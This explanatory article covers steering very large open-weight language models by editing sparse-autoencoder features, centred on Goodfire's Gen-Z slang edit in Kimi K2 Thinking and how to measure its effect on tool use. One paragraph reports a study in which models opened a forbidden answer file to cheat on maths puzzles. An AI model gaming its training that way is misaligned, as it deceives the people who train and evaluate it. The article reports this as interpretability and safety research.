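# Steering very large open-weight language models by editing internal features, and the effect on tool use and other tasks

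## How a feature inside a language model is found and edited

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, which sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next from the text so far. Some developers publish the parameters, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, read its internal state and change that state. Some open-weight models are now very large. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

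Steering means changing the numbers a language model computes while it runs, to change what it writes, without changing its parameters or the prompt. Most of the work is finding the right thing inside the model to change.

### What the model computes, token by token

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per vector. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector accumulates the output of every layer. This running vector is called the residual stream. Steering usually edits its value at a given layer for a given token, which is called an activation.

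Each layer normally adds the outputs of two blocks to each token's vector. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a plain feed-forward network, processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

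Very large models usually replace the single MLP block in a layer with a mixture of experts (MoE), a set of sub-networks with a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. Most parameters are therefore unused at any moment, which makes a trillion-parameter model practical to run. The experts still add their outputs to the same residual stream, so the arithmetic of an edit is the same as in a model without experts. But the routers in later layers also take that stream as input, so an edit could in principle change which experts they select.

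A language model runs in two phases. In prefill, it processes the text it has received, many positions at once. In decode, it generates new tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an engineering post from Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting models, explains that decode is much slower per token because the processors wait for data from memory, whereas in prefill they stay busy with arithmetic. A steering edit can act on the prompt, the new text or both. During prefill, the attention blocks store intermediate results for every prompt token, and the model uses these results when it processes later tokens. An edit to the prompt tokens can therefore still influence the answer even if it is switched off before the first new word.

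Many current models write a chain of thought, a stretch of working text, before they answer. Models that act as agents also write tool calls, structured text in which the model asks outside software to act, for example to search or to run code. A request to run a project's tests might look like this:

`{"name": "run_tests", "arguments": {"path": "src/parser.py"}}`

The outside software parses the line, runs the tests and pastes the result into the model's context. A missing brace or a misspelt name makes the call fail. The model generates the call as ordinary tokens, using the same layers that generate the conversational sentence before it.

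### Why single numbers are hard to read

A concept such as slang usually can't be found in a model by looking for one neuron whose value rises when the text is slangy, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a deliberately tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons in its MLP block. One neuron in a small model they discuss responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and they call such neurons polysemantic.

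One likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons. The patterns seldom interfere with one another because a space with thousands of dimensions has a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and only a few patterns are present at any moment.

Crowding is not the only reason a neuron may respond to several patterns. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy case with four patterns that never occur together, each predicting a different next token, and a single neuron that either fires or stays silent. If the neuron fires only for the first pattern, the model predicts the next token with certainty in a quarter of cases and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for the first two patterns, the model always splits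 its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two patterns.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are hard to interpret because, to a first approximation, it has no preferred set of axes (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). A better unit is a direction, which is a fixed combination of all the coordinates. From here on, "feature" means a direction in activation space that tends to be active when some recognisable pattern is present.

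### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network for finding such directions. Researchers run ordinary text through the language model, save the activations at one layer (for a trillion-parameter model the saving is an engineering project of its own) and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few pieces out of a large dictionary. For an activation x, one common version computes:

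z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b, then compares what remains with each of the n rows of the matrix W_enc, which gives n scores. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. TopK keeps the k largest of the others and sets the rest to zero, so that the long list z has at most k entries that are not zero. The second line, the decoder, goes back the other way. Row j of W_dec is a direction d_j in the residual stream, and the reconstruction x̂ is the offset plus the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its activation z_j. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to make the average squared error small:

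L = ‖x − x̂‖²

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) subtracts the offset before encoding, as above, while He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, use separate offsets for the encoder and decoder. They also scale every d_j to length 1, because otherwise the SAE could make an activation look small by lengthening its direction. With unit directions, z_j is the distance that feature j moves the stream.

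The person who trains an SAE chooses n, the size of the dictionary, and k, the number of entries it may use at once. A larger n allows finer distinctions. *Llama Scope* offers about 32,000 or 128,000 features per site, which is 8 or 32 times the width of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model, had about 34 million. Larger dictionaries take more computing time and can also contain more dead features. Roughly 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, compared with about 2% in a dictionary of one million. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an extra term in the loss removes almost all dead features by the end of training. A larger k makes the reconstruction more accurate but the explanation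 of each token longer, and at some point the list of active features is no more readable than the activation it replaces.

Earlier SAEs, including those of Bricken and Templeton, have no TopK step. Their training loss instead includes a penalty on the sum of the feature activations (an L1 penalty), which pushes most activations to zero but also shrinks the ones that should be large. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) cites this shrinkage as its reason for choosing TopK, where k alone enforces sparsity and the loss only has to measure reconstruction accuracy. In He and colleagues' tests, TopK cut the average number of active features from around 150 to 50 with reconstruction as good or better. However, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) kept the L1 penalty because TopK dictionaries appeared to contain some features that are active nearly all the time.

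Neither loss measures whether a feature is meaningful. An SAE is trained to compress activations well, and researchers have found empirically that many of the resulting directions correspond to something a person can recognise. These directions also differ from the model's individual neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Training doesn't name the features, so in practice another language model names each one from texts that activate it.

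### Adding, clamping and ablating

Once there is a direction, editing is simple arithmetic. Write h for the residual stream at the chosen layer and token (the same vector that the SAE received as x), and h′ for its value after the edit. The most basic edit adds a fixed multiple of a direction d:

h′ = h + αd

Here α is the steering strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Addition takes no notice of how active the feature already was. Clamping does, because it sets feature j to a chosen value c:

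h′ = h + (c − z_j)d_j

Ablation is clamping with c = 0, which removes whatever the feature was contributing and does nothing where the feature was already silent.

Suppose a slang feature is active at 2 on some token, its direction d_j has norm 1, and the stream h at that point has norm 40. Clamping the feature to 10 adds (10 − 2)d_j, a vector of norm 8, which is a fifth of the stream's norm. If the feature is at 0 on the next token, the same clamp adds 10d_j, a quarter of the stream's norm if that is still 40. On a token where the feature is already at 12, the clamp subtracts 2d_j. Steering by addition with α = 8 would add 8d_j on every token. Adding 8d_j mainly changes the stream's direction. If h has a component of 2 along d_j, it turns by about 11 degrees, while its norm rises only from 40 to about 41.2.

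The clamping formula does not specify what to do with the SAE's reconstruction error. No SAE rebuilds an activation perfectly, so x = x̂ + ε, where x̂ is the reconstruction and ε is the error. If one changes z_j to c, runs the decoder and adds ε back, the activation changes only by (c − z_j)d_j. Templeton and colleagues do this, as does Goodfire in its Llama 3 work, because it leaves whatever the SAE failed to capture unaltered. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler procedure that replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction and discards ε.

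The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. If explained variance is calculated as He and colleagues do, as 1 − ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖², then 65% leaves an unreconstructed remainder √0.35, or about 0.59, times as long as the stream. In the example above, that remainder is a vector of norm 24, three times the size of the edit. Dropping it would disturb the model on every token, even without steering, so an experimenter who saw a broken tool call could not tell whether the slang or the missing remainder had caused it.

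A feature can be clamped to a negative value, even though the encoder never outputs one. Goodfire used negative clamps to block features in Llama 3 8B. It found that preventing a behaviour often took several features, while strengthening a behaviour normally took only one. This may be partly because the dictionary contained near-duplicates and partly because later layers restore what an edit removes.

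### Directions from contrasting prompts and from probes

Directions can also come from methods other than SAEs, some of them older. In one method, researchers run the model on contrasting prompts, some that show a behaviour and some that do not, then average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering direction. Another method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether, say, the model is about to refuse a request. A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, so its list of weights is itself a direction.

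Both of these methods need a target chosen in advance and labelled examples of it, while an SAE needs neither. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once and supplies thousands or millions of directions. Some are for patterns nobody had thought to look for, though the wanted one may not be among them. Yap (2026) combines the approaches in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, training a probe on the SAE's feature activations and multiplying the probe's weights by the decoder matrix (v = W_decᵀw_probe) to get a weighted sum of many SAE directions.

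Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with difference vectors built from only one or two examples on each side. The difference vectors worked about as well as feature steering in two of seven cases (gender bias and agreement) and failed to steer usefully in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. This is limited evidence for SAEs because the team chose the seven cases from those where feature steering had already succeeded, tuned the strengths by hand and judged the outputs by eye. They also say the other methods may do as well or better with more examples.

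### Layer, position and strength

Whatever the source of the direction, the experimenter still has to decide where to apply it and how hard.

The first step is to choose a layer. Most work uses the middle of the model, because researchers think early layers deal mainly with the tokens themselves and middle layers represent more abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer for this reason, and Goodfire used layer 19 of Llama 3 8B. The choice of layer can also make an edit fail. Goodfire found that editing some features had little or no effect, although editing very similar-looking features worked reliably. It conjectured that the model builds some features over several layers. If so, an edit at one layer would change only the part built so far, and later layers would still add the rest.

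The experimenter also chooses which token positions to edit. Templeton and colleagues edited every token, including those in the prompt. Other options are to edit only newly generated tokens, only the chain of thought, or everything except tool calls. These are different interventions even when the feature and strength are the same.

Strength causes the most confusion because papers measure it in different units. Templeton and colleagues give clamp values as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and mostly tried values from −10 to 10. In the worked example, if the slang feature's highest activation were 5, clamping it to 10 would be "2×" on their scale, and "10×" would mean a value of 50, more than the length of the whole stream. They usually had to clamp features outside the observed range to get an interesting result. They guessed that this was because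 a pattern normally activates several related features together, and the clamp changes only one. At around 100× in either direction, the model typically stopped producing coherent text, for instance repeating one token endlessly. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later attempt to make a Llama model fixate on a landmark, found that the best strength was roughly half the typical size of the layer's activations, in a range so narrow that one setting rarely suited all prompts. Compared with that half, the example's edit of 8 in a stream of 40 is mild. Clamping also worked better than adding in that work.

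### From a tiny model to the Golden Gate Bridge

Feature steering with SAEs is recent. Bricken and colleagues published their one-layer study in October 2023, and a second group independently reported the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used until *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. The best-known feature in that paper responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in several languages. With the feature clamped to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a user who asked it how to spend ten dollars would be told to drive across the bridge and pay the toll.

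In these demonstrations, Anthropic chose prompts, turned a feature up and looked at the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) describes these earlier experiments as qualitative. They showed that a direction found by an SAE can cause the behaviour its label suggests, but they did not measure how well the steered model still did other tasks.

The two ordinary ways of changing a model's behavior are prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt adds text, which the model processes as usual. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which alters its parameters and in effect produces a new model. Steering leaves the prompt and parameters unchanged, needs no training once the direction exists, and can be turned up, down or off in the middle of a sentence. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only with open-weight models. Goodfire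 also claims that prompting generally changes a model's answers but not its underlying reasoning trace, whereas its steering of Kimi K2 Thinking changed the chain of thought as well. The company's post gives no measurement to support the claim about prompting.

Editing one direction at one layer can change what a model computes about a program, beyond the words it uses to describe it, which is a reason for caution. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for errors in code. When they clamped it to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on a program with a real bug, the model gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug. Turning up another feature, which tracks addition, made the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. These results are not surprising,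 since the team was targeting features that concern code.

A live demonstration on the podcast Latent Space switched on a feature for Gen-Z slang in Kimi K2, a model of about a trillion parameters. The edit was meant to change only the style of the output. However, every later layer takes the edited residual stream as input, including when the model is generating a reasoning step or the file path in a tool call. Slang in the output shows that the edit had its intended effect, but not whether it changed anything else.

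## Steering slang in Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter coding agent

Goodfire engineer Mark Bissell demonstrated the slang edit live in early February 2026 on the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, with little discussion of the engineering. Goodfire's engineering post about the same model, published on 25 February, describes data collection in detail but doesn't explain how the steering works.

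The model in the post is Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of Kimi K2 that Moonshot AI released in November 2025 (Willison, 2026, *Kimi K2.5*). Bissell says only "Kimi K2", but the model on his screen wrote a chain of thought, so it was presumably the Thinking version.

### Why Goodfire modified an inference server

To train an SAE, Goodfire wanted K2 Thinking's activations on about three billion tokens, roughly half of English Wikipedia. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a smaller model, but that a model this large needs billions because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions. Ordinary research code, which runs the model and saves a vector each time a chosen layer finishes, would take far too long. Goodfire therefore started from an inference server, software that companies use to serve a model to many users at once. SGLang and vLLM are two of the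 leading open-source servers, and Goodfire made its own modified copy (a fork) of SGLang because it judged that SGLang would need fewer changes.

Inference servers rearrange the work to run faster, which makes it harder to tell which vector belongs to which word. Four of their techniques caused problems for Goodfire, and all four also affect steering.

With continuous batching, the server merges requests as they arrive. During prefill it joins their tokens, so prompts of 400, 90 and 1,200 tokens become one block of 1,690 vectors. Anyone saving activations has to work out where each prompt begins and ends. Steering only one user's output requires the same information, because an edit to the whole block would put slang into the answers of every user with a request in it.

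Chunked prefill splits a long prompt over several passes through the model. If the first pass processes 8,192 tokens, token 50 of the second pass is token 8,242 of the prompt. An edit meant only for certain positions, such as everything after the system prompt, must use each token's position in the full prompt.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several GPUs, eight in Goodfire's case. Each GPU computes a partial result, and the GPUs then sum these so that each holds the same complete vector. Saving the vector before this sum captures only a partial result, while saving it afterwards on every GPU produces eight copies. Mistakes are more serious when steering because they change the residual stream itself. If all eight GPUs add αd before the sum, the stream moves by 8αd instead of αd. If only one GPU adds it after the sum, the GPUs continue with different versions of the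 stream.

Goodfire captured the residual stream just after the layer adds the output of its MLP block, when the GPUs have already merged their results. This is also a natural place to steer. According to *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, vLLM keeps the hidden state and the residual as separate tensors, so the steering code has to edit their sum. In mixture-of-experts layers, the edit comes after the server has combined the experts' outputs.

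The fourth technique is the CUDA graph. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, which the CPU normally launches one by one. A CUDA graph records the series once and replays all of it with a single launch. *CoRun* (2026) explains that this suits decode because each active request contributes one token, so the server can record graphs for a few batch sizes and pad to the nearest one, such as running 31 tokens through a graph made for 32. Prompt lengths vary much more, so servers commonly run prefill without graphs. A replay repeats only the recorded operations, so a line of Python that checks at every step whether the slang feature is on will not run. This is a problem if someone wants to switch steering on halfway through.

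Goodfire left support for CUDA graphs out of its harvesting server because collecting activations needs only prefill. It could generate the model's answers beforehand, then run the finished texts through the model to save their activations. Steering a live agent also needs decode, because the model has to generate new text containing the slang. Goodfire says it built its steering on top of the harvesting server, but doesn't say whether it added graph support or accepted slower generation. *Foundry* (2026) reports that turning the graphs off noticeably slows decoding. The slowdown would matter for the thousands of agent runs that a proper test needs, though hardly for a demonstration to one viewer.

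### Moving 33 terabytes off the GPUs

Goodfire's modified server saves activations without making the GPU wait for every vector to reach the CPU, because waiting would lose most of the server's speed. It first copies each activation tensor into a reserved buffer on the same GPU, which is quick, and then continues the model's computation. It also queues a small record with a pointer to the copy, details of where the tokens came from and a signal for when the copy is complete. A separate CPU thread waits for that signal and moves the data to a reserved area of main memory. Another thread splits the data into individual texts, works out each token's original position, compresses the vectors and writes them to disk.

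The vectors' tags matter as much as the vectors, because tags off by one token would point the labelling model to the wrong words.

Goodfire's figures are mostly correct. The calculations below assume two bytes per number and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide, the width that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* lists for a later model in the family.

| Goodfire's figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
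| About 33 TB on disk, compressed | 3 billion tokens × 7,168 × 2 bytes | 43 TB before compression |
| Six hours on ten nodes, at 14,000 tokens a second each | 3 billion ÷ 140,000 per second | 5.95 hours |
| "Over a year" at 100 tokens a second | 3 billion ÷ 100 per second | 347 days |
| Closer to a week for a more naive approach on the same hardware | 3 billion ÷ (10 nodes × 7 days) | About 500 tokens a second per node |

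Compression saved a little under a quarter of the space, and "over a year" is a slight exaggeration. The comparison with a week implies the modified server was up to 28 times faster than the naive approach. The whole job comes to about 480 GPU-hours, which is modest for a model of this size.

A node processing 14,000 tokens a second produces about 200 megabytes of activations a second before compression, and an ordinary solid-state drive can write data that fast. The volume of data was therefore less of an obstacle than the waiting. Storage was still the reason Goodfire kept only one layer, since saving all 61 layers listed on the K2.6 card would take about 2.6 petabytes uncompressed.

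### The live demonstration

Bissell ran a modified copy of the Kimi command-line agent in one terminal window and controlled the steering from another. The agent was connected to an eight-GPU server at Goodfire's office. He told it that the SGLang code base was slow and that he thought there was a bug, and asked it to look for the cause. While the agent was reading the files, he switched on feature 43205, which Goodfire had found to make Kimi speak in Gen-Z slang. He said the change might take about 15 seconds to appear.

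The slang then appeared in both the chain of thought and the answers. The hosts read out lines, apparently from the screen, including "Scheduler code is actually wild." Bissell pointed out that the model was still calling tools and said only its demeanour had changed.

He also called the demonstration "pretty hacky", said that someone had put it together hastily, and described it as fragile behind the scenes. He presented it mainly as a sign that interpretability methods could now run on models of this scale.

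The demonstration does show that this model can keep using tools, at least at first, under an edit strong enough for everyone watching to notice. The edit could easily have disrupted tool use, since the same layers generate the slang and the tool calls. But the task had no known answer, and the conversation moved on to how Goodfire labels features without anyone checking whether the agent had found the bug. An agent that gets an error message can also correct its call and try again, so a higher error rate could look like ordinary progress to someone watching.

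Even if every tool call in a short session works, steering could still be making tool use much less reliable. Nobody on the episode counted the calls, but if the agent had made 20 and all of them had worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, treating the calls as independent.

Switching the feature on mid-task also makes the demonstration an easier test, because the model could copy correct tool calls already in the context from before the edit. Steering from the first token would be harder.

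Bissell mentioned two other kinds of feature in Kimi, one for concision and others for the programming languages it uses. He called concision the more practical one. Neither is as clearly a matter of style as slang. A more concise agent might cut short the reasoning it needs to find a bug, and a feature that changes the programming language changes the work itself, since a correct patch in Rust doesn't help a Python project.

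Later in the episode, Bissell himself raised the problem of off-target effects, using a different feature as an example. He said that turning down a hallucination feature might leave the model unable to write creatively.

### What Goodfire has not published

Goodfire has not published the steering code, and its post treats the implementation as out of scope. Neither the post nor the podcast gives a usable steering strength, the number of runs, the share of valid tool calls or any task score with and without the edit. They also omit how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. Bissell gave only a rough size for the SAE's dictionary, 43,000 concepts, about six times the width of the residual stream.

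It is also unclear which layers were edited. The post describes collecting activations from a single layer. On the podcast, however, Bissell said "20, 30, 40" just after the feature number, which could mean three layers or three strengths. Shawn Wang, one of the hosts, later referred to Bissell steering three layers, and Bissell didn't correct him. The show notes also describe the edit as covering multiple layers.

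Goodfire may have trained several SAEs and written about the data for only one, but a single feature number fits better with one direction added at three layers, because separate SAEs number their features independently. An edit made at layer 20 is still in the stream at layer 30 unless the layers in between cancel it, so three additions of αd can add up to 3αd. In the earlier example, where a stream of norm 40 received an edit of norm 8, three such edits could total a norm of 24. If Goodfire did edit three layers this way, someone who repeated the experiment with the same α at one layer might apply as little as a third of the total edit.

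Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps with Goodfire's tools, because Goodfire retired the public interface and API for its Llama 3 SAE in February 2026, the same month as the Kimi demonstration.

### Steering beyond style

Wang told his guests that using steering to turn a model into a good legal reasoner seemed a huge stretch from the slang and Golden Gate Bridge examples the public knows. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, largely agreed. She said that Goodfire wants steering to be useful for more than style, but that something like legal reasoning would take much more sophisticated interventions and breakthroughs in learning algorithms. She thought larger models would help but not be enough. Bissell called steering perhaps the coarsest version of what full control over a model's concepts might look like.

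Deng had said earlier in the episode that Goodfire's first steering API fell short of prompting and fine-tuning, a notable admission from a company that sells interpretability tools. Outperforming those methods is a higher bar than the demonstration set. If a one-line instruction produces the same slang with less damage, there is little reason to edit activations for it.

Goodfire's later work has moved towards training. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a paper, released by the company on 5 November 2026, in which researchers use signals from inside a model as part of its training reward. In one experiment, they gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers that the models were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught the models to open the file almost every time, and Goodfire says its method sharply reduces this kind of cheating. Goodfire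 has only tested the method on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems, and the method changes parameters, so the result provides little evidence about steering a finished trillion-parameter model.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire has also claimed that researchers can now understand most neurons in models "up to trillions of parameters". The blogger Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but thinks some of the excitement went too far. He quotes a figure that roughly 90% of what Cammarata calls neuron poles have one main function, but this is a preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model. Amplifying a neuron with a clear function can still disrupt other tasks, and apparently no one has yet published a task score for the slang edit in Kimi.

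### Open tools for steering inside a server

Other groups have released code that does what Goodfire's private fork does, some of it before the Kimi demonstration. Most of this code extends vLLM.

The closest match in scale is *vLLM-Lens*, which Alan Cooney developed and the UK's AI Security Institute released. It tracks which rows of a batch belong to which request and applies each steering vector only to the request that included it. It steers on every GPU in a tensor-parallel group but saves activations from only one, since the others hold identical copies. A test on Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter successor to K2 Thinking, used four nodes of four GPUs and took 4 minutes and 26 seconds to evaluate three lie-detection probes on 371 samples. The test was of reading activations, so it gives no evidence on how well Kimi K2.5 works under steering.

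A steering request in *vLLM-lens* specifies the vector, the layers, the scale, the token positions and whether to match norms. If Goodfire published those five settings for feature 43205, others could repeat the edit.

IBM's plug-in handles the problem of CUDA graphs by building the steering operation into the recorded graph by default (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*). Users can override the method, coefficient, layers and vector for each request. Ko, Fang and colleagues describe the slowdown in decoding as small. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* gives a hypothetical example in which a bank's assistant recommends a rival's similarly named product 1% of the time, and the bank uses the plug-in to find and correct the cause.

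Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured how much steering slows a model. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and steering vectors of all zeros, so the edit took computing time without changing the output. With steering at all 28 layers and many requests at once, throughput fell by 12.3% for short outputs and 6.5% for long ones. With a single request, which is closer to Bissell's demonstration, their figures imply a fall of 21% for short outputs and 16% for long ones. They didn't test a model close to a trillion parameters. EasySteer can also limit an edit to prefill, decode or particular tokens, and can change the scores that a mixture-of-experts router uses to pick experts.

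That control over positions matters in the Kimi case because Goodfire doesn't say whether its edit was active while the model was writing tool calls. If the code skipped those tokens, it is much less surprising that the tool calls still worked.

Servers can also spoil an experiment without any error message. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an older version of vLLM sometimes recomputed the stored results for earlier tokens without the steering. It also reports some numerical instability in long reasoning traces. Both problems could affect a long agent run, so an experimenter should log which tokens received the edit. The *VERS* team audited its runs this way.

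### Turning the demonstration into a measurement

The experiment is to run the agent with and without the slang edit on a large set of coding tasks that have automatic tests, and count how many it solves in each case. The difficult parts are choosing the edit fairly and doing enough runs.

An outside group could do this now on Kimi K2.5, but it would need to find its own slang direction. Goodfire hasn't released its direction for K2 Thinking, and that direction might not work on K2.5, which Moonshot AI trained on roughly 15 trillion more tokens. The group should first check that its server runs the model correctly. Moonshot AI provides a tool for this, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with K2.6.

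The next choice is how strongly to steer. Bas (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered 50 behaviours, including style cues, and found that the intended trait first grows with strength and then declines. A single strength could therefore be too weak to matter or already past the peak. *How Far Can You Steer* (2026) uses a sensible procedure. It tries a range of strengths, chooses one that changes the behaviour while keeping lost capability within set limits, then freezes that choice and tests it again on new data. Retesting on the original tasks would make the strength look safer than it is, because the experimenter chose it partly for lucky results on those tasks. The paper also reports the size of the edit relative to the typical size of the residual stream, so that others can compare it across models.

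The comparison needs three controls. The first is a run with the steering code active and α set to zero, which *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses to measure drift between the original model and the serving software. The second steers in a random direction with an edit the same size as the slang edit, to show how much damage any edit of that size would do. The third uses a prompt asking for slang and no steering. If the prompted agent loses as many tasks as the steered one, the loss comes from talking in slang, however it is induced.

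With per-request steering, all these conditions can run on the same server and in the same batches. The log for each run should include how slangy the text is, whether each tool call parses and names a real tool with valid arguments, how many steps the agent takes, and whether the final code passes the tests. Counting steps matters because an agent that recovers from more errors may solve the same tasks but use more compute.

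Suppose the unsteered agent solves 60% of tasks and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 55%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (two-sided) and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.55, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the two chosen error rates. The bracket is 0.24 + 0.2475 and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives about 1,530 runs per arm, or 3,060 for the basic comparison. Detecting a fall to 50% would need only about 385 runs per arm. With 50 runs per arm, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±19 percentage points, too wide to reliably detect a five-point loss.

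This is a lot of runs, but it is feasible. If each took ten minutes and the server could handle 30 at once, the basic comparison would take 17 hours.

Running both versions of the agent on the same tasks can reduce the number needed. The comparison then depends only on tasks that one version solves and the other fails. If the edit turned 10% of tasks from success to failure and 5% from failure to success, about 470 tasks, or 940 runs, would be enough. The reduction depends on how consistent the agent is, and there would be almost none if its successes were close to random from run to run.

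Tool calls take fewer runs to study because each run contains many of them. Detecting a rise in invalid calls from 1% to 2% takes roughly 2,300 calls per arm, or 77 runs of 30 calls each. The real number would be higher because errors tend to cluster within runs. If errors were independent, even this small rise would increase the chance of at least one invalid call in a 30-call run from 26% to 45%.

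Failing to find a loss does not show that Kimi's tool use stays intact. The experimenter has to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, then show that the true loss is very probably smaller. With a limit of five percentage points and a true success rate of 60% in both arms, this takes about 1,510 runs per arm, almost as many as the test for a fall requires.

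## How features are labelled, and whether the labels predict what steering does

To amplify a slang feature, researchers must first find it among the roughly 43,000 features in Kimi K2's SAE. They usually search short descriptions of the features that another language model has written, a process called automated labelling.

The labelling model normally receives only text that activates the feature. Someone who wants to steer a model needs to know what that model will write when the feature is increased, which can differ a lot from the text that activates it.

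### Writing the label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source labelling pipeline from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The researchers ran ten million tokens from a public collection of training text through a model and its SAE, and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 examples of 32 tokens, marked the tokens that activated it and listed how strongly. They then had Llama 3.1 70B describe what the examples had in common. They put the cost at $200 per million features. At that rate, labelling all of Kimi's features would cost less than $10, not counting the expense of running Kimi.

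The text sample limits the evidence available to the labelling model. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of each layer's features activated no more than 200 times in the ten million tokens, and 15% never activated. A pattern that depends on several paragraphs also won't show up in 32 tokens, and Paulo and colleagues expected poor labels for features that respond to such patterns.

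The label also depends on which examples the labelling model is given, and the ones that activate the feature most can be misleading. In an invented case, a feature's 40 strongest examples all contain phrases such as "no cap" and "lowkey", and the labelling model writes "Gen-Z slang". But the examples come from articles that explain slang to parents, and the feature activates more weakly on legal glossaries, medical leaflets and software manuals. It responds to terms that the text is defining. Turning it up to make a coding agent use slang might instead make the agent define every variable.

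Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's strongest activations with labels written from the whole range. Labels from the strongest activations were shorter, more specific and better at ruling out text where the feature is inactive, but they missed more of the weak activations. When given examples from the whole range, the labelling model sometimes writes a label too broad to be useful. "A term being defined" is a good label for the invented feature, but "informative text" would be too broad, even though it would fit most of the examples.

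### Scoring the label

To check a label, researchers give it to a language model and ask where the feature should be active in other text. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced this method in May 2023, for single neurons. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model, then used each explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. Each explanation was scored on how well these predictions matched the real activations, which is called simulation scoring. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said the vast majority scored poorly. In EleutherAI's tests, labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons.

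Simulation is expensive, so researchers usually run it on few passages, many of them the feature's strongest examples. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests that also use passages where the feature is silent:

- **Detection:** a language model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing:** each passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether the marks are in the right places.
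- **Embedding:** a small model turns the label and the passages into vectors, and the test is whether the label lies closer to the passages that activate the feature.
- **Surprisal:** the test is whether reading the label first makes the activating passages easier for a language model to predict.

With Llama 70B as the scorer, detection cost about $590 per 100,000 features and fuzzing about $680, while token-by-token simulation cost $18,700. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. The other two methods were below 0.35.

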